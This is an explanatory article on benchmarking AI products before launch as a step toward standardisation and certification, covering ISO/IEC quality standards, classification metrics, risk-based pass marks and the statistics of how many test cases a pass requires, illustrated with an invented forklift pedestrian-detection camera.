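# Benchmarking AI products before market launch as the first stage of certification

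## What are benchmarking, standardisation and certification, and how are they linked?

Before a company sells a product that relies on artificial intelligence (AI), it can benchmark the product by measuring how well it works against a target fixed in advance. Benchmarking is commonly described as the first of three stages in product development, all of which are much older than AI. The second is standardisation, in which an industry agrees how to run such tests and what results they must produce. The third is certification, in which an independent body confirms in writing that a particular product meets the requirements.

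Suppose a company builds a camera system for forklift trucks that uses a model trained on warehouse footage to detect people near the truck and sound an alarm in the cab. (The truck maker Hyster sells a camera that alerts the driver when it detects the shape of a pedestrian.) The company decides that the system may miss at most one person in 200. It then benchmarks the system by staging 3,000 approaches in warehouses that do not appear in the training footage, and counts six misses. Other makers test similar cameras in their own ways, so a buyer cannot compare the figures. A committee of manufacturers, warehouse operators and test laboratories therefore agrees on one test and the worst result that still passes, and a standards body publishes them as a standard. The company then sends a unit to a certification body, which checks it against the standard and issues a certificate. Real products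 seldom go through these stages in such a simple sequence.

### Benchmarks

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write many of their computing standards together. Their technical report *Overview of differentiated benchmarking of AI system quality characteristics* (ISO/IEC TR 42106, 2026) defines a benchmark as a "reference point against which comparisons can be made". Benchmarking means comparing things with each other, or with a benchmark, to evaluate some characteristic. For an AI system, this is a quality characteristic, such as how often the system gives the right answer.

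This definition is broad. For the forklift company, the reference point could be the figure of one miss in 200, a rival's camera or a human spotter. AI researchers usually use the word "benchmark" more narrowly, to mean a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs for testing image classifiers, is a familiar example. *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI* (Winfield and Studley, 2023) similarly describes benchmarks as sets of standardised tests.

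Running a product on a set of test cases yields a metric, which is a number computed from the results, such as the share of people a forklift camera misses. Whether a miss rate of 0.2% is good enough depends on the pass mark, the minimum standard of performance on that metric (here, the highest miss rate allowed). Somebody has to set the pass mark before the test. Research benchmarks often have no pass mark. *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025) describes benchmarking in computing as a way to assess relative performance, typically against a baseline. A buyer could use a ranking of ten forklift cameras to find the best one, but would still not know whether any of them is safe to rely on.

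Winfield and Studley trace the word "benchmark" to the practice of fixing rifles to a bench, so that the spread of shots on the target reflected the rifle and not the marksman. The word is also used in surveying. When the ISO/IEC committee behind TR 42106 searched three terminology databases, it reduced 76 results to 14 definitions, and the meanings it found included a permanent mark and a point of fixed location. The rifle is the better analogy for a product test, because the bench keeps everything constant except the item being tested.

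### Standards

A standard is a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. Winfield and Studley quote this wording from BS 0, the British standard on how to write standards, and divide technical standards into five types. The last column of the table shows what each type might contain for the forklift camera.

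| Type | What it is | Forklift example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | An explicit set of requirements | The alarm must sound within a set time after a person enters the danger zone |
| Test method | A definitive procedure that produces a test result | Where the person stands, in what light, and what counts as a detection |
| Practice or procedure | Instructions for performing an operation | How to mount and align the camera |
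| Guidelines | Information or options, with no required course of action | When a camera is a better choice than mirrors or radar |
| Definition | Formally established terminology | The meaning of "detection zone" |

Typically only specifications, test methods and practices give a product something to conform to. One document can mix several types, and it can be exact about one property of a product but vague about another that matters nearly as much. The real standard closest to the invented forklift standard is ISO's *Earth-moving machinery* (2017), which covers object detection systems on construction machines. It defines the detection zone, limits the detection time to 300 milliseconds and prescribes test procedures for radar, ultrasonic and camera-based systems. An annex gives advice on choosing between them. The general requirements are much looser about false alarms, which "should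 be minimized", and set no numerical limit, although the annex warns that operators can ignore an alarm that goes off too often.

Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, though the pressure to follow one can be strong. Winfield and Studley give the example of the British wiring standard BS 7671, described in its own text as "the most widely accepted way to demonstrate compliance" with the legislation on electrical installations. The European Union formalises this link between standards and law through harmonised standards, which are European standards written by standards bodies at the European Commission's request and cited in the EU's Official Journal. A product that meets one gains a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) explains that the EU AI Act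 relies on harmonised standards and, for accuracy, also on benchmarks.

### Conformity assessment and certification

Conformity assessment means checking a product against requirements. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary standard for the field, defines it as "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled", though the outcome can be negative. Testing is one part of the process. Somebody tests the product by a set procedure, reviews the results, decides whether they show that the product meets the requirements, and only then issues a statement of conformity. Issuing that statement is called attestation. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), stress that a test provides a basis for an attestation but does not include one. When a company advertises a benchmark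 score, it has published a measurement, but nobody has yet attested that the product meets any requirements.

Who does the checking makes a large difference. The provider is the company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. It can test its own product and attest to the result, and ISO/IEC's vocabulary reserves the word "declaration" for this. A consultant's check is not independent if the consultant acts on the provider's behalf and under its control. Buyers can also check products. For example, a warehouse chain might try ten cameras before it orders 500. StandardsPortal, a guide from the American National Standards Institute, notes that a buyer's test can sometimes serve as a basis for later certification. ISO/IEC's vocabulary puts consumer organisations, and even some regulators, in the same category as buyers because they represent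 users' interests.

Certification is what ISO calls "written assurance (a certificate)" from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. An independent body has no stake in the product as its maker or user, so a company cannot certify itself. ISO writes standards but leaves certification to outside bodies, and accreditation bodies check whether those certifiers are competent. A notified body is an organisation that an EU state has designated to carry out the conformity assessments that EU law requires.

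A certificate gives confidence only in what its requirements cover. In an example from Carnahan and Phelps, a standard that covers the electrical safety of a coffee pot's cord gives no confidence in the heating element. Similarly, a certificate for the loudness of the forklift alarm would not cover how often the camera misses people.

### Three milestones, or informal and formal standards

The three-stage account appears in *Producing Artificial Intelligent Systems* (2024), a Springer volume edited by Maria Isabel Aldinhas Ferreira. The publisher's description calls benchmarking, standardisation and certification milestones in the "developmental loop of all products in developed economies". "All products" is an overstatement, because many goods are sold without a certificate. The volume's own opening chapter, by Winfield and Studley, gives the example of personal care robots, which a regulator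 oversees in hospitals and care homes but nobody oversees in private homes. The account works better as a list of what a product needs for strangers to trust it.

Winfield and Studley link these concepts differently. They argue that ethics underpins standards and standards underpin regulation, which includes certification when safety is at stake. Benchmarks both complement and underpin formal standards. They are informal standards that a research community develops without a standards body's drafting and approval procedures. NIST's test courses for mobile robots are an example. The individual tests are made of wood, so other laboratories can reproduce them easily and cheaply, and robots in different places can face the same obstacles without a law or contract requiring it.

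Developers use benchmarks to choose which AI models to develop further or deploy. *The Benchmark Trap* describes how many benchmarks have become de facto standards through these choices.

Laboratories that beat the previous best score on a benchmark collect praise, downloads, citations and public trust, according to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), and this draws others to the same tests. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) finds that some outdated or flawed benchmarks remain in use because of their historical ties to influential models, and proposes criteria for retiring them. A formal standard, by contrast, has a committee whose job includes revising it. The term "informal standard" therefore fairly describes the influence of these tests, but should not be read as a judgement of their quality. Winfield and Studley themselves hold that rigorous review and approval separate standards from benchmarks.

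### Does benchmarking come first?

Benchmarking often comes before standardisation in the history of a technology. A committee can hardly agree on a test for something that nobody has tried to measure, and BS 0 recommends that standards rest on the consolidated results of science, technology and experience. ISO's standard for earth-moving machinery followed the technology. Its 2017 edition added three annexes to cover newer devices, including a test procedure for vision systems that recognise shapes. Something similar is happening with language models. Researchers had been scoring them on benchmarks for years when NIST asked for public comments, until the end of March 2026, on draft practices for running such evaluations (announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*).

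For a single product, the order is often reversed. A company that starts work today on a person-detecting camera for excavators will find that the test procedure and the 300-millisecond limit already exist, so its first benchmark run is practice for a test that others wrote. Carnahan and Phelps describe the same situation with water pipes, where one standard can set both the pressure a pipe must withstand and the method for testing a sample. The ISO/IEC committee's draft also allows for this, since its list of possible reference points includes "a standard against which results can be measured or evaluated".

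Testing also takes place during and after certification. *Certification of Machine Learning Applications in the Context of Trustworthy AI* argues that certification should include testing the components of an AI system, as well as assessing its conformity to standards. After issuing a certificate, the certifier can repeat its checks, a practice known as surveillance, and can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the product no longer meets the requirements. If certified forklift cameras turned out to miss kneeling people, the next set of test cases should cover them, and the next edition of the standard probably should too. The word "loop" in the description of the Springer volume therefore fits this process better than "milestones". Many technologies are benchmarked before they are standardised or certified, but individual products only sometimes follow that order.

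### Why AI products need testing on cases

Testing matters more for machine learning than for ordinary software. A programmer writes the rules of an ordinary program, and a colleague can read them and, in the ideal case, prove that they are correct. A machine-learning system gets its behaviour from data, through an optimisation procedure that adjusts up to billions of numbers until the outputs fit the training examples, without anyone writing the rules. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, warn that such a system may handle three or four inputs properly and fail on another among them. For example, a detector might find a worker in a yellow vest but miss the same worker in a grey coat, and an engineer could read all of its code without noticing the fault.

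Nobody can test every input, so a sample has to represent the rest. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes this point about benchmarks in general. Nessler and colleagues want testers to draw cases independently and at random from the situations in which people will use the product, and to count successes and failures. Under mild conditions, the success rate in the test should then hold on average in later use.

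To draw test cases at random, a tester needs a precise description of the operating domain, which is the range of real cases the product will meet. Nessler and colleagues think that the intended purpose, meaning the use, users and conditions for which the provider says it made the product, is too vague on its own. They imagine a knife whose intended purpose is cutting vegetables. Its makers trained it on some apples, broccoli and ripe watermelons, and it squashes cucumbers that are not straight and fails most of the time outside the kitchen. For the forklift camera, describing the operating domain means specifying the trucks, the mounting heights, the lighting and the clothes people wear, among other things.

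Even when the domain is clear, leakage and distribution shift can make the result misleading. Leakage occurs when information about test cases enters a system's development, through the training data or the engineers' memory, and inflates its score. The usual protection is a sealed test set, which an independent party holds and never shows to developers. NIST has launched an evaluation programme on this principle, starting with models that handle both images and text, as reported in PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Distribution shift, which a sealed test set does not prevent, is a difference between the cases a system was built or tested on and those it meets in use. For example, if a warehouse opens a cold store where lenses fog up, its cameras there are working outside the domain of the test.

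Nessler and colleagues rank statistical testing above every other safeguard, including human oversight. One of them, Doms, works for TÜV AUSTRIA, a certification company, so the position is not disinterested, but the argument for random sampling doesn't depend on the ranking. The ranking is more doubtful because, as the ISO/IEC committee points out in its draft, people who work beside an AI system may accept its suggestions by default, or mistrust and ignore them. A test that finds six misses in 3,000 approaches measures the camera's performance, but a pedestrian's safety also depends on whether the driver brakes.

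All of this is easier for a product with a single purpose. The EU AI Act's pre-market requirements apply to high-risk AI systems, in categories set out by the law, and many of these systems have a fairly definite use. A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, can do many tasks and go into many products, so its operating domain is far harder to define.

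## How is a product's purpose turned into metrics and pass marks?

The provider can set a pass mark only after stating what the product is for, describing the cases it will have to handle, deciding which of its qualities matter and choosing metrics that measure them. A mistake in an early step carries through to the later ones, so a product can pass a carefully run test that measures the wrong thing.

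### Intended purpose and operating domain

The purpose "detects people" is too vague to test. The maker of the forklift camera could write that the system warns a forklift driver inside a warehouse early enough to stop before hitting someone on foot. Under this wording, a correct detection that comes too late is a failure, and so is an alarm the driver cannot hear. Outdoor yards fall outside the purpose, so the test doesn't need to include rain.

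The provider should also say who the user is. Nessler and colleagues contrast a car's navigation system with an app that identifies mushrooms. The maker of the navigation system can expect an experienced driver who can judge whether a suggested route is legal and passable. The app will probably attract people who know little about mushrooms and may eat whatever it labels edible. An error in the app is more dangerous because its user is much less likely to notice it.

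Nobody can write down the probability of every scene a camera might record, so Nessler and colleagues want providers to describe the operating domain as a procedure for collecting one random case at a time. For the forklift camera, a tester might pick a customer's warehouse at random, then a truck, then a moment in the working day, and record the next time someone walks near the truck. The description is clear enough when engineers who know the field but didn't help develop the product all understand it the same way. Following the procedure also shows how often danger arises in ordinary use, which the provider needs to know to set the pass mark.

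### Which qualities to test

A forklift camera that detects every person is still a bad product if its software crashes twice a shift. The standard ISO/IEC 25059 lists the qualities an AI system can have, so that a provider can check whether its requirements leave any out. European standards bodies adopted the 2023 first edition unchanged as ISO/IEC's *Quality model for AI systems* (2024). The draft second edition, *Quality models for AI systems* (2025) from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), divides product quality into nine characteristics, each with several sub-characteristics. The last column of the table gives invented examples for the forklift camera.

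| Characteristic | Some sub-characteristics | What a forklift test could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Functional suitability | Correctness, completeness, adaptability | Share of people missed |
| Performance efficiency | Time behaviour, resource utilisation | Delay between a person's appearance and the alarm |
| Compatibility | Co-existence, interoperability | Whether the alarm works alongside the truck's other electronics |
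| Interaction capability | Learnability, user controllability, transparency | Share of new drivers who understand the alarm |
| Reliability | Availability, fault tolerance, robustness | Share of people missed with a dirty lens |
| Security | Integrity, resistance, intervenability | Whether an outsider can switch off the alarm |
| Maintainability | Modifiability, testability | Time needed to install and retest an update |
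| Flexibility | Adaptability, installability | Share of people missed on another make of truck |
| Safety | Fail safe, hazard warning | Whether the driver gets a warning when the camera fails |

Robustness, transparency and intervenability (how far an operator can step in to prevent harm) are among the sub-characteristics added for AI, which the general software model lacks. The second edition added safety. The first edition had eight product characteristics and covered health risks in a separate model of quality in use.

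The standard also amends the usual account of functional correctness, the degree to which a product gives correct results with the precision needed. An early draft, ISO/IEC's *Quality model for AI systems* (2022), explains that machine-learning systems do not usually achieve this in all circumstances, because a certain error rate is expected. Testers therefore have to measure both correct and incorrect results carefully. Brake software that failed once in 200 uses would be defective, but a person detector with that error rate might be the best on the market. The draft also warns of trade-offs. For example, a smaller model might raise the alarm sooner but miss more people.

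The companion document, ISO/IEC's *Guidance for quality evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) systems* (2024), suggests ways to test each quality. For correctness, these include expert panels when a system replaces expert judgement, simulation when it acts on the physical world, and field trials when test conditions may differ from real ones. For robustness, the guidance recommends testing the full range of normal conditions, then adding rare and abnormal events to find where the system fails. It leaves out exact measurements and thresholds because these depend on the system. A provider can use the two documents to find qualities it has overlooked, but they do not specify how good the product must be.

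Providers also have few established metrics for most of the list. The final draft of ISO/IEC TR 42106 (December 2025) notes that existing metrics mainly measure functional suitability and appear to leave out reliability, usability, maintainability and security. Most published scores for AI systems measure how often the system is right.

### The common metrics

Suppose a system screens 10,000 people for a disease that 100 of them have. It raises an alarm for 90 of the 100 who are ill and 990 of the 9,900 who are healthy. This gives 90 true positives (TP), 10 false negatives (FN), 990 false positives (FP) and 8,910 true negatives (TN). Most of the common metrics are ratios of these four counts.

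| Metric | In words | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, or recall | Share of ill people for whom the alarm goes off | TP / (TP + FN) | 90 / 100 = 90% |
| Specificity | Share of healthy people for whom it stays silent | TN / (TN + FP) | 8,910 / 9,900 = 90% |
| Precision | Share of alarms that are right | TP / (TP + FP) | 90 / 1,080 = 8.3% |
| Accuracy | Share of all people classified correctly | (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) | 9,000 / 10,000 = 90% |
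| F1 score | Harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 180 / 1,180 = 0.15 |

The miss rate, which the forklift company used, is 100% minus the sensitivity. These terms are easy to confuse. Even the ISO/IEC committee's 2024 draft of TR 42106 mistakenly described specificity as a model's ability to avoid false negatives rather than false positives.

Many systems give each case a score and flag the case if its score exceeds a cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more ill people but produces more false alarms. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate, which is 1 minus specificity, for every possible cut-off. The area under this curve is 1 for a system that separates ill people from healthy people perfectly and 0.5 for one that guesses at random. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen ill person gets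 a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person, with ties counting as half.

Systems that locate objects in images need another metric, because they can find the right kind of object in the wrong place. Testers compare the box that the system draws with a box drawn by a person. They divide the area that the boxes share by the total area that they cover, and accept the detection if the result is high enough. As the cut-off changes, precision and recall change too. Average precision (AP) is the precision averaged over all recall values, or the area under the precision-recall curve. The testers calculate it separately for each class of object, such as pedestrians or street signs. Mean average precision (mAP) is the ordinary average over all *n* classes:

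mAP = (AP₁ + AP₂ + … + APₙ) / n

ISO and IEC are drafting a standard for measuring such results, *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks*. It will replace a 2022 specification that covered only classification.

### How metrics mislead

The screening system correctly classifies 90% of ill people and 90% of healthy people, yet only 90 of its 1,080 alarms are correct. Healthy people outnumber ill people by 99 to 1, so the 10% of healthy people it wrongly flags far outnumber the ill people it detects. Accuracy does not reveal this problem, since a system that never raised an alarm would be 99% accurate.

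Precision also depends on the mix of cases in the test. If the provider tried the same system on 5,000 ill people and 5,000 healthy people, 90% of the alarms would be right, but the figure would be lower in a hospital where a smaller share of patients is ill. Testers sometimes have good reason to include extra dangerous cases, since these are rare and matter most. Nessler and colleagues accept this if the testers adjust the metrics for the changed mix and can justify the adjustment mathematically.

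Averages over classes can hide a dangerous weakness. Suppose a detector for a driverless car has an average precision of 0.60 on pedestrians and 0.95 on each of nine other classes. Its mean average precision is (0.60 + 9 × 0.95) / 10 = 0.915. A rival that scores 0.90 on all ten classes would rank below it, despite being far better at detecting pedestrians. The usual version of the metric counts every class equally, however often it appears, so the pedestrian score has only a tenth of the weight. The ISO/IEC committee gives a similar warning in its final draft, but attributes the problem to unimportant objects being more common in the data, which doesn't quite fit this version of the metric. A separate pass mark for pedestrians would solve the problem in either case.

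The same thing can happen within a single class. The forklift camera missed six people in 3,000 approaches, a miss rate of 0.2%. If all six misses were among 150 approaches involving people in dark clothing, the miss rate for that group was 4%. ISO/IEC's evaluation guidance recommends testing on known groups for this reason.

Some metrics also don't reflect how many predictions people can act on. The ISO/IEC committee objects that using the F1 score or the area under the ROC curve, both common in healthcare, assumes "plentiful" clinical resources to follow up a model's predictions. Suppose a clinic has time to examine only 100 of the 1,080 people flagged by the screening system. It needs to know how many of the 100 people with the highest scores are ill, which top-k precision measures. Two systems could have the same F1 score even if one has 60 ill people in its top 100 and the other has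 20. The clinic also cannot compare a product advertised by its F1 score with one advertised by its area under the curve.

Another weakness of the area under the curve as a basis for approving a product is that it summarises every possible cut-off, including many that no clinic would choose, while the product will normally run at only one. An approval test should fix that cut-off in advance and apply it to cases that were not used to choose it.

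### From tolerable risk to a pass mark

Nessler and colleagues argue that pass marks must come from an analysis of the product's risks. In conventional engineering, as they describe it, a risk analyst takes the likelihood of a failure as given. An engineer might look up how often a type of hydraulic hose bursts, then decide whether the machine needs a second one. With machine learning, developers can change the likelihood of a wrong output, for example by training the model further. The risk analysis should therefore set a target for that likelihood, which becomes the pass mark. In 2023, they complained that none of the regulations and standards then in draft enforced this link between risk analysis and pass marks.

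The calculation is short. Take the following invented figures for a forklift camera, where one "use" is a single trip across the warehouse:

- The tolerable level of harm is one injury in 100,000 uses.
- A dangerous situation arises in 1 of every 100 uses.
- When the camera misses a person, the driver notices in time in 9 cases out of 10.

An injury requires a dangerous situation, a miss by the camera and a miss by the driver, so:

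injuries per use = share of uses with danger × camera's miss rate × share of misses that the driver does not catch

1/100,000 = 1/100 × miss rate × 1/10

The highest acceptable miss rate is therefore 1/100. The camera may miss at most 1% of dangerous cases, which means a sensitivity of at least 99%. To check this, imagine ten million uses. Danger arises in 100,000 of them, the camera misses 1,000, the driver catches 900 of those, and 100 people are hurt, which is one in 100,000 uses. (Showing that a camera really meets this mark takes a large number of test cases.)

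The driver's catch rate is probably the least certain figure, and it has a large effect. If the driver catches 8 misses in 10 instead of 9, the highest acceptable miss rate falls to 0.5%, which happens to be the forklift company's original limit of one person in 200. If the driver catches only half, the acceptable miss rate falls to 0.2%. The catch rate can also fall after the sale if drivers grow overconfident in the alarm. The camera and the driver may also miss the same people, since someone in dark clothes in a dim aisle is hard for both to detect. Instead of guessing the catch rate, a provider would do better to measure it on real misses, with drivers who have used the alarm for months.

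Estimates of how often a danger will occur can also be wrong. The ISO/IEC committee criticises risk matrices, which rate risks by likelihood and severity, partly because people who judge from experience tend to underestimate the probability of unlikely events. It concludes that analysts who use these matrices inevitably understate the expected risk. "Inevitably" seems too strong for a warehouse that keeps good records of near misses, but the maker of a new product may have no such records.

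The test needs a pass mark for false alarms as well as one for misses, because a camera that sounded the alarm constantly would never miss anyone. With a specificity of 90%, 1,000 uses would bring 99 false alarms and about 10 real ones, and drivers would soon start ignoring the alarms. With a specificity of 99%, there would be about one false alarm for each real one. The camera has to meet both pass marks at the same cut-off.

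Nessler and colleagues want metrics and minimum values for all the risks of an application, including discrimination and failure to do what an average user can fairly expect. Their example of a fair expectation is that a robotaxi should drive towards the passenger's destination. Some evaluators instead combine such measurements into a single score. Trenta (2024), in *AI Evaluation and ISO Standards*, gives a formula that divides each measurement by the best value on record, multiplies the results by weights and adds them up. Suppose a forklift camera reaches 60% of the best value for detecting people and 100% for speed and ease of installation. With weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, it scores 0.80, ahead of a rival that reaches 75% on all three, even though the rival is better at detecting people. Trenta recommends a score for industry use but considers a pass/fail result sufficient for certification.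 Separate pass marks are better for safety, because speed and ease of installation don't protect a person the camera fails to detect.

### Who decides what risk is tolerable?

Someone must set the minimum requirements before pass marks can be calculated. Nessler and colleagues call this "a most delicate task" because it involves both safety and ethics, but they do not say who should make the final decision. ISO/IEC's evaluation guidance covers a related decision, recommending that developers choose final settings, such as the cut-off, together with the business users.

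This is sensible for a spam filter, where the business that chose the setting is also the one that loses an email. It is less satisfactory for the forklift camera, because the business user, the warehouse operator, pays for every unnecessary stop, while the people most likely to be hit are workers on foot. The provider also has an interest in a lenient mark. There is a good case for giving the decision to a body in which the people at risk have a voice, such as a safety regulator or a standards committee with worker representatives.

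Providers can reply that outsiders may set a pass mark that no product can meet, which would keep useful products off the market. On the invented figures, a driver with no camera who overlooks 1 person in 10 would cause one injury in 1,000 uses. A camera that misses 5% of dangerous cases would reduce this to one in 20,000, if the driver stayed equally alert. That is a twentyfold improvement, but the camera still fails because the tolerable level was one in 100,000. Rejecting it would leave more people injured until something better arrived. But if it passed, buyers would take the remaining risk to be acceptable, and providers would have less incentive to build a better camera.

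This is a disagreement about whether to compare a product with an absolute limit or with current practice. More testing will not resolve it, but testing can supply the figures that the decision depends on, and the provider is usually best placed to collect them. Whoever sets the limit should publish it with the assumptions behind it, so that others can challenge a figure such as a catch rate of 9 in 10.

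### Graded benchmarking

A shop could use the same person detector to count its visitors. Missing 1 visitor in 20 would slightly distort a sales report, so a test designed for forklifts would waste money. TR 42106 covers matching the test to the stakes, which the ISO/IEC committee calls differentiated or graded benchmarking. The introduction to the 2026 edition compares two uses of estimates of people's disposable income. A simple statistical model that a company uses to target advertisements has low complexity and low potential impact, while a large neural network that a bank uses to decide on housing loans is high in both.

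The committee argues in the final draft that comprehensive benchmarking of every AI system would require a great deal of expertise and money. If the testing burden grows with the potential for harm, developers of harmless products can innovate freely while dangerous products still face strict tests. A pass mark derived from risk already works this way to some extent, since a lower tolerance for harm makes the mark stricter. Grading products by potential harm also determines which other qualities to test and how independent the testers must be.

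One way to grade systems is to sort them into classes. The committee describes a five-class scheme from the German government's Data Ethics Commission. Class 1 systems have little or no potential for harm, and their providers have basic duties such as correctness checks and transparency. Class 3 adds third-party audits, and class 4 adds continuous monitoring, robust fail-safes and regular reports to the authorities. Authorities remove class 5 products from the market. Such schemes are easy to understand and document, but they place every system on a single scale, which makes it hard to classify a product that rarely injures anyone but often discriminates.

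The committee instead proposes "levels of specification". Each level would have a table of quality characteristics and testing actions, with the relevant standard in each cell, so that a developer could look up what to do. In the 2024 committee draft, six of the eight rows in the sample table for low-risk systems are blank. The committee also acknowledges in the draft that the boundaries between levels can be arbitrary, because the levels divide a continuous range of harm.

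### Three examples from TR 42106

In its 2024 draft, the ISO/IEC committee tested how much existing frameworks help by applying them to three systems. For each system, it looked for advice in the German scheme and in ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage their AI work. The 2026 edition keeps the draft's three headings.

The first system, VTrain, recommends training courses. It uses records of about 120,000 employees and 5,000 courses to find people with similar course histories, and suggests the courses those people took. Its developers measured how many of the predicted courses employees in the test set had taken. They worried about bias in the data and about the stress of being steered towards courses by a model that nobody can interpret. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to assess and document effects on groups of people, but the committee found no specific benchmark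 in it, such as precision for each group. The developers' metric also rewards the system for predicting courses that people would have chosen anyway, whether or not those courses helped them.

A customer-service chatbot is the second example. Its operator measured how accurately it recognised what customers wanted, how many questions it answered satisfactorily and how customers rated it. It was known to struggle with ambiguous questions and messages that mix languages. Here ISO/IEC 42001 calls for documented testing measures and criteria for their use. The committee suggests that a concrete benchmark could be the average number of prompts a customer needs to recover from a misunderstanding. It places both the chatbot and VTrain in class 1 or 2 of the German scheme.

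The third system has much more potential for harm. It groups sequences of nursing orders from a hospital's records into typical treatment pathways, then recommends steps to move patients smoothly through the hospital. Its metrics were the complexity of the pathways and the length of patients' stays. Neither measures whether patients recover, and a hospital could shorten stays by sending people home too early. The provider's main concern was bias within and between hospitals, but the committee again found no benchmark for this in ISO/IEC 42001. As an example of one, the committee suggests comparing patients' satisfaction with treatment across hospitals. It puts the system in class 4 or 5, which leaves open whether a hospital could use it under strict audit or not at all.

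The committee concludes in all three cases that current approaches are necessary but not sufficient. ISO/IEC 42001 could not set a single number that would suit a course recommender, a chatbot and a hospital. A certificate under that standard covers how an organisation manages its AI, and does not give a buyer the miss rate of a particular product. Numerical limits have to come from a risk analysis of the product or from a standard for one type of product, such as the one that sets a 300-millisecond detection limit for earth-moving machinery.

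## How many test cases does a pass need?

The forklift camera missed six people in 3,000 approaches, or 0.2%, which is well below its limit of 0.5%. Another 3,000 approaches would probably have produced a different count, perhaps four or nine, because who walks past the truck, and in what light, varies by chance. So 0.2% is only an estimate of the camera's true miss rate, the share of people it would miss over an unlimited number of approaches. The limit applies to that true rate, which nobody can observe.

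### The bound has to clear the pass mark

The tester therefore needs to estimate how high the camera's true failure rate could plausibly be. The usual method is to find the 95% upper confidence bound, which is the failure rate at which a result this good or better would occur only 5% of the time. The product should pass only if this bound, and not just the score, is within the limit. For six misses in 3,000, the bound is 0.39%, so the camera meets its limit of 0.5%. If drivers caught only half of the camera's misses, the limit would have to be 0.2%. The camera's score would match that limit exactly, but it should fail because its bound is almost twice as high.

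If a product fails on *k* of *n* independent random cases, the bound is the value of *p* that solves:

P(*k* or fewer failures in *n* cases, if the true failure rate is *p*) = 0.05

This is the Clopper-Pearson bound. It is called exact because it uses the binomial distribution itself, without a bell curve as an approximation. Suppose a system classifies 475 of 500 cases correctly. With 25 failures in 500, the equation gives *p* = 6.9%, so the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the system is right at least 93.1% of the time. A provider could truthfully advertise a score of 95%, and the system would still fail a pass mark of 94%. (The two-sided 95% interval runs from 92.7% to 96.7%. Its lower end is further down because it divides the 5% between both ends, but a pass/fail decision needs only one end.)

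The 95% describes the testing procedure, under which a product whose true failure rate is at or above the limit will pass at most 5% of the time. The 95% level is a convention, and the car industry sometimes uses 50% for vehicle components, according to Kalra and Paddock's RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety* (2016).

Anyone can calculate a bound from the number of failures and the number of cases, but AI companies often leave one of them out. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, looked at nine public documents on the safety of leading models and found only one rate of harmful outputs reported with both numbers.

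### Tests with no failures

The smallest test that can support a claim is one with no failures at all. A product that fails on a share *p* of cases handles one random case correctly with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* cases in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of *p* with 95% confidence, the tester needs enough cases to bring this probability down to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

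A limit of 1% requires 299 cases, and a limit of 0.1% requires 2,995. Because ln(0.05) is close to −3, dividing 3 by the limit gives a good approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three.

A limit ten times stricter requires about ten times as many test cases, so small tests reveal little about rare failures. Kaur applies this to AdvBench, a set of 520 prompts that try to get harmful answers out of a language model. A model that gave a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 would still have a 59% chance of getting through all 520 without one. A clean result supports an upper bound of 0.57% on the rate of harmful answers, or about one in 174. That bound is useful for a harm that occurs once in 100 prompts, but nearly useless for one that occurs once in 10,000.

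A single failure doesn't have to end the test, but allowing for one makes the test longer. With a limit of 1%, the tester needs 473 cases to allow one failure and 628 to allow two. The tester has to set the allowance before the test starts. Suppose a tester plans 299 cases, sees one failure, and then carries on to 473, hoping to see no more. A product with a failure rate of 1% could then pass with either no failures in 299 cases or one in 473, and its chance of passing would rise from 5% to 7.6%.

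Some methods for calculating uncertainty give misleading results when there are no failures. *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* (2026) proposes an acceptance test in which stakeholders first agree on a numerical limit and testers draw a sample from each important group of cases. The testers then calculate a confidence interval by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the test results to see how much the score varies. Finally, they calculate a capability index and use it to accept or reject the product. This procedure is sensible for a metric such as average accuracy. But if the product passed every case, every new sample also has a perfect score, so a simple bootstrap interval has zero width and implies that there is no uncertainty, even after only 20 cases. The exact upper bound on the failure rate after 20 passes in 20 cases is 14%.

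### False passes and false rejections

The calculation so far limits only the chance of passing a bad product. A test can also reject a good one, and short tests often do. A camera with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, has a chance of only 0.995²⁹⁹, or about 22%, of getting through 299 approaches without a miss. The table gives the chance of passing each of three tests with the same 1% limit.

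| True failure rate | 299 cases, no failures allowed | 628 cases, 2 allowed | 2,000 cases, 12 allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 97% | almost 100% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 39% | 79% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| 2% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

All three tests are about equally hard on bad products. The longest one is much fairer to good ones.

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives a formula for choosing the size of a test with both errors in view. If *p₀* is the limit and *p* is the failure rate that the provider expects, a 5% chance of a false pass and a 20% chance of a false rejection require roughly:

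*n* = (0.842 √(*p*(1 − *p*)) + 1.645 √(*p₀*(1 − *p₀*)))² / (*p₀* − *p*)²

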